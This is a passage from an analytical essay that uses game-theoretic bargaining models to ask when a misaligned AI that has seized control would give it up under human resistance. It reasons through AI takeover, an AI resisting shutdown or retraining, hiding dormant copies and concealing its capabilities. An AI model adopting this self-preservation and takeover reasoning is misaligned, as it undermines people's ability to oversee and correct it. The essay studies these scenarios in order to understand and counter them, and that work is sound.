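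Uncertainty about the resisters could make an AI give up even when they have no way to defeat it. Asako's *One-Sided Games in a War of Attrition* models a contest in which only one player can be forced to surrender, and the other is unsure how robust that player is. The player that can't be forced to surrender may still capitulate. It also gives in earlier if its opponent's costs are higher, presumably because a side with high costs will keep fighting only if it expects a concession soon. This result deserves some of the same suspicion as the earlier one, in which the side with more at stake quit first, because it rests on the same reasoning.

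### Long wars

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, objects that many wars last too long to fit the theory that wars end when the two sides have learned enough about each other. The theory fits interstate wars reasonably well. The 78 fought between 1816 and 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, and only six went on for five years or more. But of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell quotes Fearon's observation that after a few years of an insurgency, fighters on both sides usually have an accurate understanding of each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve. Another decade of fighting is therefore hard to explain by their need to find out who is stronger.

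Learning can also make a war more likely. In Powell's example, Britain in the late 1930s was uncertain about Hitler's aims and made a series of concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly confident that he was an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. People who learned what an AI intended to do with their farmland might respond the same way.

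Powell's own explanation is a commitment problem that arises when power is shifting between the opponents, but it also fits the evidence poorly. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, points out that if commitment problems alone explained war, wars would end only in military defeat or when something outside the conflict made agreements enforceable. Yet most interstate wars end in negotiated settlements, as do perhaps a third of civil wars. Neither explanation is necessary, since Slantchev (2003), in *The Power to Hurt*, shows that fully informed states can fight wasteful wars even when peace is available. In the simple war of attrition, too, both sides know everything relevant from the start and still use up the prize's value by fighting over it.

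Resistance to an AI that already ran a country's infrastructure would probably look more like an insurgency than a war between states. Historically, what the two sides learn during a conflict has done less to end insurgencies early than any other kind of conflict.

### Judging the odds against an AI

Goldstein argues that humans and AIs would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win. A score on a multiple-choice benchmark doesn't translate into a probability of military victory. The fighting might be over information and computer networks, where there is little past experience, and biological or chemical weapons might not affect an AI. People can't read an AI's plans from its trained network, and its behaviour in a new situation may not resemble its behaviour in tests. An AI would also make decisions much faster than people, and nobody knows how much that would help it.

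These problems make the outcome hard to predict, but two equally uncertain sides could still agree on the odds. Goldstein accepts this and gives further reasons to expect disagreement. Humans and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently. People convinced that an AI can only be a docile tool will in effect put their own chance of victory at 100 per cent. Each side also has a reason to bluff, and bluffing may work better than usual when so little is certain.

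Goldstein mainly explains why a war might start, and some of these reasons would weaken once an AI had taken control. Few people living under it would still think it docile, and they would have a record of clashes to study, though the AI would still be opaque and fast. Most of the reasons also concern how hard it would be for people to judge an AI, whereas an AI judging people could draw on centuries of records about how long they resist and what makes them stop.

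The AI might therefore learn much faster than its opponents. Suppose it thinks the resisters are equally likely to be a strong movement that wins 60 per cent of clashes or a weak one that wins 40 per cent. If they win 6 of the first 10, the chance that they are strong rises only to 69 per cent. If they win 60 of the first 100, it rises above 99.9 per cent. An AI that could monitor thousands of small clashes, or learn as much from one as a human general learns from ten, would become that certain sooner.

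Whether the AI then left would depend on what it had learned. In the earlier example, it left after 30 periods of resistance had led it to lower its estimate of the chance of collapse from 10 per cent to 5. An AI that learned faster might reach the lower estimate in three periods and leave, sparing everyone most of the war. But it might confirm the higher estimate just as quickly, and then the resisters could no longer hope to discourage it merely by holding out. There is some reason to expect the second result more often, because an AI that was good at forecasting would have estimated the resistance before it seized control and been less likely to go ahead if it expected to be driven out. It would usually leave early only if the resistance surprised it.

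Fast learning by one side also isn't enough for a settlement. Suppose the AI knows that its chance of winning is 60 per cent, the resisters think it is 30 per cent, and each side would again lose 0.1 by fighting. The AI wants at least 0.5 and the resisters will concede at most 0.4. They can't agree until the resisters' estimate reaches 40 per cent, so the slower learner determines how long the war lasts. The AI could tell them the true figure, but they would have good reason to suspect a bluff. If they had instead put its chance at 80 per cent, they would have conceded up to 0.9, and the AI would have had no reason to correct them.

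## The case that retreat is too dangerous

France had somewhere safe to retreat to when it gave up Algeria. Its government and most of its citizens were across the Mediterranean, and no Algerian government was going to invade and abolish the French state. An AI that gave up control might have no such place. The people it had ruled could shut it down, retrain it to have different goals, or hunt for its surviving copies. An AI that expected this might keep fighting long after France would have left, because fighting on could serve its goals better than giving up.

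By itself, a low exit value raises the AI's break-even cost, which makes the resisters' task harder but not hopeless. People could also try to raise the exit value by promising to spare the AI. The more serious claim is that nobody could make that promise believable, because people would be strong enough to break it once the AI had withdrawn.

### Why a promise of safety fails

Powell works out when such promises fail. In the model, two sides divide a benefit worth 1 in every period, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Either side can fight at any time, which destroys part of the benefit but permanently settles who gets the rest. One side expects to become stronger. If the AI withdrew, that side would be the people, who would regain the power stations, networks and weapons that the AI now controls.

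To stop the AI from fighting now, the people must offer it at least as much as it could expect to get by fighting. They can give it everything this period, which is worth 1. In later periods they would insist on at least what they could win by force, so they can credibly promise the AI only the rest.

Let A be what the AI can expect from fighting now, H what the people can expect from fighting now, and H′ what they could expect from fighting next period. Let B be the value of the benefit over all periods, and δ the discount factor. The best credible offer is then 1 + δ(B − H′), and the AI fights if A is larger. Because B = 1 + δB, this is the same as

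δH′ − H > B − (A + H).

No settlement holds if the people's power grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount that both sides together would save by not fighting.

In the bargaining model, the AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 1, and fighting costs each side 0.1. The AI therefore expects 0.5 from fighting, and the people expect 0.3. Suppose that withdrawing would cut the AI's chance in any later fight to 10 per cent, and that the handover is too quick for discounting to matter. After the handover, the people would expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from fighting, so they would never need to leave the AI more than 0.2. Even if they promised it 0.6, it would expect to end up with at most 0.2, which is less than the 0.5 it can expect from fighting now. In Powell's terms, the people's power grows by 0.5 but the surplus from avoiding a fight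 is only 0.2, which leaves a shortfall of 0.3.

People would therefore have to give this AI at least 0.3 irrevocably to get it to leave. Even that may be too little, because the figure of 0.2 assumes that they would leave the AI as much as they could concede without preferring a fight. If they drove the hardest possible bargain, they would leave it only what it could win by force, which is nothing when its chance of winning is 10 per cent. They would then have to give it the full 0.5 irrevocably. Whether guarantees or payments could achieve this is a separate problem.

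The result depends on how far withdrawal cuts the AI's chances of winning a later fight. If they fell only to 40 per cent, the people would expect 0.5 from that fight and could credibly leave the AI 0.5, which is enough for it to accept. So the AI could give up a great deal as long as it kept most of its defences. Resistance also matters, because if fighting cost the AI 0.4 instead of 0.1, it would expect only 0.2 from fighting on, which the people could credibly leave it. In this example the danger of retreat quadruples the cost that resisters have to impose, but that cost is still finite.

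Powell also reinterprets the case of an AI with all-or-nothing goals. An AI that valued a share x at x squared had no division of the prize that both sides preferred to fighting. But the two sides could draw lots, with a 60 per cent chance that the AI gets everything. The draw is worth 0.6 to the AI and 0.4 to the people, which is 0.1 more than each would get by fighting. However, an AI that lost the draw would still have its data centres and its 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so it would have reason to fight anyway.

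### Giving ground slowly

Powell's condition concerns the shift in a single period, which suggests that an AI might retreat safely if it did so slowly. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) studies disputes over sources of power, such as territory. In each period one state demands a new division and the other accepts it or fights. Each side's odds in a war depend on how much territory it held in the previous period. Fearon proves that there is no war, even though every concession makes the next demand harder to resist, provided that neither state is risk-seeking, the territory is perfectly divisible, and the odds change smoothly as it changes hands. The stronger bargainer takes territory in amounts just small enough that the other state would rather lose them than fight.

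Suppose an AI holds 60 per cent of a territory and its chance of winning a war always equals its share. The whole territory yields a benefit of 1 per period, which is worth 20 in total at a discount factor of 0.95, and fighting a war would reduce the AI's payoff by 2. By Fearon's formula, the people can take 2 × (1 − 0.95)², or 0.005 of the territory, in each period. After 120 periods the AI has nothing left, yet it would never have done better by fighting. At the outset, its shrinking territory is worth 10 to it, the same as its expected payoff from a war (0.6 × 20 − 2).

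This is a good answer to the claim that an AI with no safe exit would never leave. The AI in this example doesn't need anyone's promise, because it is compensated in advance by its time in control. But a more patient AI would leave much more slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99 and losses from war still at a tenth of the total, each slice is only 0.001 and the retreat takes 600 periods. If a period is a month, that is 50 years instead of ten.

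The AI might also be able to retreat only part of the way. Fearon finds that if small losses of territory greatly worsen a side's odds of winning, the weaker side shrinks to nothing or almost nothing. If such losses affect the odds less, concessions lead to a stable division. In the example with the discount factor of 0.95, suppose that losing ten percentage points of territory takes only five points off the AI's chance of winning. The retreat then stops with the AI holding 30 per cent of the territory. An AI with an easily defended core could withdraw to it and stay there.

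The smoothness assumption fails where a small piece of territory sharply changes the odds of winning a war. The standard example is the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. A state may prefer war to giving up such a place, even if it would gladly have traded the land for a promise of no further demands. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size in the odds can cause war if the sides are patient enough. Powell shows that this result depends on the losses from war becoming trivial compared with the future at stake. If war always destroys a fifth of the benefits, and the side giving ground also makes the offers, war follows only if the jump is at least 25 percentage points.

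### Off-switches and self-improvement

Goldstein applies this reasoning to two things that people and AI systems might bargain over, an off-switch and a right to self-improvement. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, so the agreement itself would shift power. A right to self-improvement would shift power towards the AI, and Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on it, because even a little improvement would give the AI a little more power.

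Fearon's result makes that sound less bad, since a series of small shifts lets rational opponents avoid war. Goldstein accepts that gradual shifts may leave room for bargaining, and worries most about abilities that appear suddenly as developers train AI systems with more data and computing power. The case therefore depends on whether people and an AI could exchange this kind of power in small pieces.

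An off-switch seems partly divisible. If an AI ran in 20 data centres, people could get a switch for one and later another. They could also get a switch that took a week to work, which would give them less power than an instant one. But if any surviving copy could rebuild the rest, the AI would still be fairly safe after conceding 19 switches, and conceding the last would remove nearly all of its protection. An AI might therefore concede the first 19 but go to war to keep people from getting the last.

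Sudden shifts can happen even when nothing changes hands. Powell points out that a side that decides to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to attack first. Suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize. If attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points, and being attacked first lowers it by the same amount, every division of the prize leaves at least one side better off attacking. An off-switch would give people a very large advantage of this kind, because an AI can't respond while it is off.

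### Giving up the power to break a promise

If the people's future strength is the obstacle, they could give some of it up in advance. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proves that when two sides can trade the sources of their military strength as well as the thing they are fighting over, no shift in power causes war, however large or fast. He gives the example of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, which was building a fleet that alarmed Britain, agreed to scrap many of the new battleships along with older ones. In the example above, people could leave the AI in charge of its own power supply and defences, so that its chance of winning a later war stayed at 40 per cent or more, though they would then have to live with an AI that could still fight them.

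Chadefaux notes that this solution can fail because a side can't hand over knowledge or experience. People who had learned during an occupation how to disable the AI would still know how afterwards. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems to, because knowledge is of little military use without equipment, and a side can give up equipment. The solution can also fail when a capability can't be divided, like a country's first nuclear weapon.

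The most troubling exception arises when the prize is a source of power, as computing hardware would be. War can then break out if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does, because the rising side won't make large concessions now for later gains. Chadefaux suggests that the most dangerous pairing would be a declining autocracy and a rising democracy, but warns that nobody can readily observe how patient a government is. A far-sighted AI giving way to elected governments would fit that description closely.

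### Promises in both directions

People have a similar problem convincing each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not trample them if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. It concludes that this would be very hard if the rivals were confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it, but more feasible if they were unsure. An AI might likewise accept some risk of betrayal. Suppose people promise it a share of 0.6, and it gets nothing if they break their word. It expects 0.5 from fighting, so it should retreat if it thinks they are more than 83 per cent likely to keep the promise.

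An AI that gave up control may need many governments to keep their promises not to destroy it, which would be hard to guarantee. If ten governments could each destroy the AI, and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all ten would do so is only 60 per cent. Elections would also keep changing who was in charge. Divisions among the people resisting the AI would therefore give it a reason to stay in control, whereas political divisions helped push France out of Algeria.

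The AI would have just as much trouble reassuring people. If Anyone Builds It's *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, imagines a young AI that people could still shut down and that offers them a large share of the universe's resources if they let it grow. The supplement argues that they should refuse, because the AI probably wouldn't value keeping promises for their own sake, and once it was powerful nobody could punish it for breaking them. Even if it could bind itself, people couldn't tell a real commitment from a false one.

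An AI that withdraws grows weaker, so people could punish it at first, and its promise matters mainly if it might recover. The supplement also gives the example of European colonists, who broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist. In a withdrawal, people would be gaining strength, so the example is at least as much a warning to the AI as to people.

Agents that could read each other's code might escape this problem. *If Anyone Builds It* describes simple programs that cooperate with another program only if they can prove that it will cooperate with them. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies other ways AI systems might make binding commitments. But people can't read an AI's intentions from its code, and the AI can't check a parliament's intentions this way because a parliament has no code.

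A promise to surrender every copy would be especially hard to check. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that there is "no single plug to pull", because strong AI systems run across many computers, and that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. An AI could hand over every known data centre and leave a copy on a disk in a warehouse. Suppose people think there is an even chance that a hidden copy exists, and each search would find it half the time. After three searches that find nothing, they should still put the chance of a hidden copy at 11 per cent.

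Finding a hidden copy might not show that the AI had planned to return, since it might have kept the copy in case people betrayed it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tests of AI capability. If people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and concealment is easy enough, highly capable systems will hide their abilities whether or not their goals conflict with ours, so concealment is no evidence of bad intentions. But people who suspected a hidden copy would want to keep the means to destroy the AI, which would give it more reason to hide one.

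Mohseni adds that any device for binding a powerful AI is most likely to work if people build it while they still have leverage, meaning something they can withhold from the AI or inflict on it if no agreement is reached. By the same logic, an AI that is about to withdraw should insist on its guarantees first, because afterwards it will have much less to bargain with.

### Where an AI could go

Peter Salib, a law professor quoted in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, says of powerless agents, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." Rulers and rebels who fear for their lives are in a similar position. So even people who would like to destroy the AI might gain from giving it a safe way to retreat.

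France also had a coastline, and the economist Thomas Schelling observed that wars often stop at conspicuous boundaries such as rivers and shores, because each side can see when the other has crossed one. Drawing on Schelling, Goldstein argues that AI systems may have no territory with boundaries like these. Their data centres may be inside human cities, where an attack would kill many people. Distance, which weakens an army far from home, might give neither side much protection. Goldstein suggests that people could create a state for AI systems, perhaps in Antarctica, so that any conflict would be about its borders.

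A more modest refuge would be a data centre enclave, one or more sites that people agreed to leave alone. The AI could keep running there, do research and perhaps sell its services. But it would depend on outside suppliers for spare parts and probably for electricity, and people would know exactly where it was. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that authorities have to know where AI hardware is to inspect it or shut it down. An enclave open enough to inspection to reassure people would therefore also be easy to attack.

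A small enclave might survive because it was not worth attacking. In Fearon's model, the state that makes the offers never disappears completely, since some holding is always too small to be worth a war. If people are certain to win a war but would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting it, they will tolerate an enclave that holds less than 0.1 of the prize. This could suit an AI that needed little space. But this reasoning depends on small holdings bringing little power. An enclave that could design a better AI might become dangerous without expanding, and people would then have a reason to destroy it early.

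Dormant copies take fewer resources to keep and are much harder to find, but they do nothing for the AI's goals until someone or something runs them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a copy is revived after 20 periods, in a position worth 50 on the scale where uncontested control is worth 100. With a discount factor of 0.95, that prospect is worth about 1.8 today. The AI that was losing 5 a period to resistance would leave only for an exit worth about 34.5, so hidden copies would barely affect its decision, though they could still frighten people badly. Unless people had agreed to revive it, a hidden copy would be valuable to the AI only because it might come back, so anything that made people safer from it, such as tracking the chips it would need, would also make it less valuable to the AI.

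Powell describes a second route to war, which doesn't require a shift in power and fits the case of dormant copies well. A side may fight because guarding against a threat indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate it. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the indefinite cost of deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war". In Powell's model, if two very patient sides spend more than a fifth of their combined resources guarding against each other, and war would permanently destroy a fifth, at least one of them does better to attack. For people hunting an AI, the equivalent of war might be wiping or scrapping much of the world's computing equipment.

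An AI that retreated to space would come closest to France's position. It would be far from its enemies, and if its goals were open-ended, the resources there could be worth far more than anything it gave up. It might also have little reason to come back. Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing if an AI can get what it wants without taking anything of theirs, but adds that an AI with insatiable goals would want their resources too. An AI could also grow much stronger beyond human reach and then return. By Powell's mechanism, the prospect of that shift in power would give people a reason to attack before the launch. Only an AI that was already very capable could retreat this way, because it would need rockets, factories and some way of repairing itself far from Earth.

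A state might instead take the AI in, as some governments have taken in deposed dictators. The host could supply electricity, legal protection and an army in return for the AI's help. Other states would fear that help, and they might threaten the host or pay it to give the AI up. The AI would also rely on a government that could change its mind or fall. A weak host might be easier for the AI to dominate, but Goldstein suggests that other countries could commit in advance to intervening if AI systems revolted in a weak state.

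The AI might also be safe anywhere if people needed it. In Mohseni's model, a powerful AI that doesn't care about people leaves them a good share only if it depends on them or they can harm it enough. After a withdrawal the positions would be reversed, and people might spare an AI that still ran their hospitals and power grids because destroying it would hurt them. The AI would then have leverage and would not need to trust anyone. But Mohseni shows that a supplier has no leverage if an identical one can replace it. If people could get another AI, or a retrained version of this one, to do the same work, they would have little reason to spare it.

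### Whether the AI's own end matters

So far, the AI could gain from withdrawing only if it survived. But an AI might care only about what happens in the world, and value its own survival only as a means to that. Its exit value would then depend on how well its goals were achieved after it was gone.

Suppose an AI wants to protect coral reefs and expects people to look after them fairly well without it. If that outcome is worth 40 to it, its break-even cost in the earlier example is 10 − 5.8, or 4.2 a period. It would withdraw if resistance cost 5 a period, even if it was certain that people would delete it the next day. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* relies on similar reasoning. It proposes offering a retired AI resources to spend in the future in return for revealing how it had secretly sabotaged safety research. The AI might accept because it has no other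 good way to further its values.

This kind of AI would still have to worry that people would break their promises once it was no longer there to object. It could count on them to do what they already wanted, such as saving reefs, and it could count on any irreversible steps they took before it left. It might also fear retraining more than deletion, because retraining could turn its abilities against its goals, while deletion would remove one supporter of them.

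Many misaligned AIs may not be so selfless. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects that many potential ones will either have clearly self-regarding preferences or be quite uncertain about what they would value on reflection. An uncertain AI might want to survive to find out. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* also warns that powerful AIs with scope-sensitive preferences, which keep valuing larger amounts of what they want, would ignore an offer and try to take over. Suppose such an AI wanted to turn as much of the universe as possible into something useless to people. It could expect almost none of that to happen once it was gone, so even if it didn't care about surviving for its own sake, it would have little reason to give up control.

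## The case that resisters cannot impose enough

An AI could follow the stopping rule perfectly and still never give up control, if people could not do enough damage to make keeping control worse for it than giving it up. How likely this is depends on how much damage people could do compared with what the AI would lose by giving up control.

### How much people must be able to destroy

Mohseni gives a precise version of this worry, using a model in which people and a powerful AI divide a fixed stock of resources. People get a share x (not the exit value here), and the AI gets 1 − x. The AI turns its share into whatever it values, and would produce κ if it had all the resources and people's full cooperation.

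Two other quantities describe the AI's position. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it keeps if people stop working with it, ranging from 0 for an AI that can do nothing without them to 1 for an AI that doesn't need them. The cost of conflict, γ, is the fraction of κ that the AI would lose in output if bargaining failed and people fought it.

Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all. With a deal, it produces κ(1 − x). Without one, it keeps all the resources but works at reduced productivity and suffers the damage, which leaves it with κ(θ − γ). It therefore prefers the deal if

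x < (1 − θ) + γ.

The first term on the right is what people can withhold, and the second is what they can destroy. If θ is 0.7 and people can destroy 5 per cent of the AI's possible output, the AI would concede a share of up to 0.35 to keep their cooperation, provided the share is also enough to sustain the work it relies on. If θ rises to 1, the AI would concede only up to 0.05.

Mohseni then works out what share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Human welfare in the model is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is people's share of resources and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1. They reach the same welfare whenever sx = 1, so the share they need is 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for people, they need a tenth of the resources. A fully independent AI would agree to that only if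 people could destroy more than 10 per cent of its possible output. If productivity only tripled, people would have to be able to destroy more than a third.

As an AI grows, people may be able to destroy only a smaller share of its output. Suppose they can destroy a fixed 20 units. That is 20 per cent of the output of an AI that can produce 100 units, but only 2 per cent for one that can produce 1,000. Mohseni expects γ to fall in this way, but acknowledges that this is an assumption, not a result of the model. The assumption would be wrong if the damage grew as fast as the AI's output. For instance, cutting the power to a data centre that has become ten times as productive destroys ten times as much output.

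The share that people need could also shrink as fast as γ does. If people can destroy 20 units and s is 10, the condition holds until the AI can produce 200 units. If s is 50, it holds until 1,000. Mohseni doubts that the share could keep shrinking indefinitely, because people need land, food and energy, and technology reduces the amounts they need only up to a point.

Damage that the AI can repair matters much less than these percentages suggest. For an AI with a discount factor of 0.95, a steady output lasting forever is worth 20 periods of output today, so destroying one period's output removes only 5 per cent of the total value. With a discount factor of 0.99, it removes only 1 per cent. To remove 10 per cent, people would have to destroy a tenth of the AI's output in every period or do lasting harm. The model also assumes that people would carry out the threat, even though the fight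 might hurt them far more than it hurt the AI.

Mohseni's model applies to withdrawal only indirectly, because nobody in it occupies anything or decides to leave. The closest link is to Fearon's bargaining range. An AI that is certain to win, but would lose γ by fighting, accepts any share above 1 − γ. If γ is 0.05, it would hand back up to 5 per cent of the resources to end the resistance. That would be a partial withdrawal, but it would leave people poorer than they were before AI. So the AI might still concede something when Mohseni's condition fails.

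Meeting the condition would not free people either, because an AI could leave them as rich as before and still rule them. In an extension of the model where people also value being able to correct the AI, Mohseni finds that they end up worse off than before AI when it has nearly all the bargaining power, unless it cares about them to some extent. This holds even if the AI's own goals are limited.

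### What people use up

People need a lot of resources compared with the damage they could threaten to do, at least while they all live on one planet. If eight billion people lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, they would take up about 4 per cent of the world's land, not counting the land needed to grow their food. Farming currently uses about a third of the world's land.

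An AI that wanted the land people use would compare the resources they consume with what it would lose by removing them. People could bargain for no more than it would lose by removing them. If the AI ran on many sites around the world, it might lose less in a war, even one in which people used every nuclear weapon, than by letting them keep consuming as they do now. In that case, people couldn't secure anything like their present numbers and living standards by threatening to fight.

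This argument is plausible for an AI that is short of everything people use. But an AI that had just taken control might be short of chips and electricity and have no use for most farmland. The argument is stronger if the AI wants to grow as fast as possible, because resources it gets early would help it acquire more. The argument is also about whether people could keep their present living standards. People who couldn't threaten enough damage to keep everything they have might still be able to keep some of it.

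### When the prize is enormous

Suppose that the AI with an exit value of 20 wants resources without limit, and values uncontested control at 10,000 instead of 100. Its break-even cost rises from 7.1 a period to

0.1 × 10,000 − 20 × 0.145 = 997.1.

Resisters would have to do about 140 times as much damage as before. A better exit would hardly help either. An AI losing 5 a period would leave only if its exit value reached about 6,860, up from 34.5.

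Numbers like these are plausible for an AI that could expand into space. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, notes that Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. An AI that captured all of the Sun's light would have about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists industrial expansion that could boil the oceans among the ways a takeover might kill people.

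Yudkowsky disagrees with people who think an AI would spare Earth because the solar system is so big. Leaving Earth its sunlight would deprive the AI of very little energy, but a man with $170 billion doesn't send a stranger $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. An AI that didn't care about people and had nothing to fear from them would have no reason to be more generous.

However, if people want so little, they don't need much leverage to get it. By Mohseni's condition, an AI would leave Earth its sunlight if people could destroy even a billionth of its output. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partially misaligned AIs, describes an AI that is almost certain to win but offers people 0.1 per cent of the reachable universe to avoid the risk of losing. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, a 0.1 per cent chance of losing everything is enough to make that offer worthwhile.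 A very large prize therefore makes an AI much less willing to give up everything, but may also make Earth a trivial concession.

The prize is also a reason for the AI to stay only if leaving would put the prize out of reach. Suppose nearly all of the 10,000 lies beyond Earth and the AI could still pursue it after withdrawing, so that leaving is worth 9,990. The AI would then leave at once, even if the resistance did it no damage, because waiting for the resistance to collapse would delay the rest of its plans. An AI that still needed Earth's mines and factories to build its spacecraft could not leave and still pursue the prize.

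The losses from resistance can also grow with the prize. Goldstein uses a version of the bargaining model in which war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. If that fraction is a fifth and the AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the prize to the AI, whether the prize is 100 or 10,000. How much the losses grow, if at all, depends on what the resisters damage. An AI that wanted to reach other stars would lose far more if its only launch site were destroyed than one that wanted to run a single country, but it might lose no more than the second AI if an office block burned down.

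Finally, a prize of 10,000 matters to the AI only to the extent that it expects to win it. If the chance that the resistance collapses were 0.1 per cent per period instead of 10 per cent, the break-even cost would fall from 997 to about 9. The claim that the stakes make the threshold too high for resisters to reach therefore assumes that the AI still has a reasonable chance of ending the resistance.

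### Whether anyone could deter a rogue AI

Three writers associated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, doubt that threats would work at all. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write that a powerful AI outside human control "cannot be coerced by the promise of retaliation". They argue that deterrence requires an adversary that perceives threats, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that an uncontrolled AI is unlikely to have those incentives. They add that sanctions, legal liability and even force may have no effect on an AI once it can copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power and energy.

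The argument about incentives is hard to accept as it stands. Generous and colleagues describe the AI as self-preserving, so it has something to lose, and an AI able to outmanoeuvre governments could presumably recognise a threat. It might misread signals that human governments understand, such as a troop movement meant as a warning. But if resisters are already destroying its equipment, the AI bears the loss whether or not it understands the message.

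The argument about capability is much stronger, and it is compatible with the stopping rule. It holds that the AI can weigh costs properly, but threats fail because people can't carry them out. If the AI had copied itself, it would survive the loss of one data centre, but losing chips would still reduce its output. A thousand copies sharing half as many chips can do only about half as much work. Elsewhere, the same paper says only that such an AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten", which is easier to defend.

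### Limited goals and short horizons

An AI might not want unlimited resources. Suppose its success is 1 − e^(−10y), where y is its share of all resources. Mohseni uses this formula for people when s is 10. With half of all resources, this AI would achieve more than 99 per cent of its maximum success. If fighting carried a 1 per cent risk of losing everything, the AI would give up as much as 54 per cent of the resources to avoid that risk. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would give up only 1 per cent.

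But a limited goal makes ordinary sabotage less effective. Destroying a tenth of this AI's resources would reduce its success by less than a hundredth of 1 per cent, because it has far more than it needs. Resisters would have to threaten its survival or the small part of its resources that it needs.

A small concern for people also has more effect if the AI's goal is limited. Mohseni allows the AI to put some weight on human welfare and the rest on its own output. Suppose the AI is fully independent and people need a tenth of the resources. If its possible output is worth 1, it must give human welfare at least 14 per cent of the weight to leave them that tenth willingly. If its output is worth 100, it must give at least 94 per cent, and at 1,000, over 99 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's units for the two sides' welfare, but with an insatiable goal the required weight approaches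 100 per cent as the AI becomes more capable, which does not happen with a limited goal.

Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. About 42 per cent required a weight of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's output grew with its capability, and none did when that value did not grow. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they show how much of the pessimism comes from assuming insatiable goals.

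Discounting can shrink the stakes in a similar way. A prize of 10,000 that arrives after 100 periods is worth 59 today to an AI with a discount factor of 0.95, but about 3,660 to one with a factor of 0.99. Saklakov finds that a very short-sighted AI would not seize control at all. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would accept a 50 per cent risk of shutdown at every step rather than confront people, even if it would lose only the reward for the step it spent confronting them.

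Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, concludes that attempts to make an AI myopic could backfire if it took control anyway. The paper considers an AI so strong that people can neither punish it nor escape. It can take everything they have, which leaves them little reason to produce more, or it can tax them and leave them enough to keep working. Suppose that taking everything brings it 10 now and 2 in every later period, while a tax brings 6 in every period. The AI gains 4 now by taking everything but loses 4 in each later period, so it prefers the tax if its discount factor is above 0.5. Thompson therefore expects a patient AI to rule as a "rational autocrat".

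This suggests that an AI might treat people well, but it also makes the AI less likely to withdraw. The stopping rule counts the tax as part of b, the AI's gain each period from the part it controls, so a net tax of 6 a period would raise the break-even cost from 7.1 to 13.1. People who produce more for the AI give it more reason to keep controlling them, unless they can refuse to work.

### An AI that still needs people

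Early on, people could probably refuse to cooperate. An AI that seized control before robots could do most physical work would depend on people to make its chips and keep its power stations running. If its independence were 0.5, it would concede up to half of all resources to keep their cooperation, even if they couldn't destroy anything. They could impose that loss just by refusing to work, so they might easily reach the threshold.

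The AI's dependence on human labour might not last. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a self-preserving AI would have reason to end it, so that nobody could turn the AI off. In the meantime it could pay people to work for it, covertly influence leaders or hack infrastructure. A deal with such an AI would probably hold only until it could take over. An AI that already had control would have the same incentives, so resisters who waited for a better moment to strike might find that the AI no longer needed them.

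Leverage would also be uneven. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5 per cent of the population controls something the AI depends on, such as its computing supply chain. This group stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI puts no weight on human welfare. For the rest of the population to stay better off when θ is only 0.5, that weight must be at least 0.81. The gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict, but both assumptions seem reasonable. An AI might therefore offer generous terms to the chip-makers and keep control of everyone else.

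Thompson describes how people could use their labour against an AI that gets only one chance to rob them. They produce just enough to live on, so there is almost nothing to steal. If the AI is patient enough, it pays them in advance for goods they haven't made yet. Otherwise it ignores them, because the energy, computing power and attention it would need to rob them are more useful elsewhere.

A fully independent AI could make everything for itself, so it would have no reason to pay people, but it would also have no reason to rule them for their work. Suppose uncontested control were worth 21 to it and leaving were worth 20. Its break-even cost would be 2.1 − 2.9, which is below zero, so it would leave even if nobody resisted.

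An AI that would give up control has to have little use for anything people own. Mohseni points out that an AI that wanted people's land, energy and materials could leave them worse off without a war, by outbidding them. It might also want to keep control for its own safety, if it feared that people would attack it or build a rival. In both cases, no longer needing human labour would remove one of the AI's reasons to keep control, but also the leverage people had through their work.

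## The case for making withdrawal worth more

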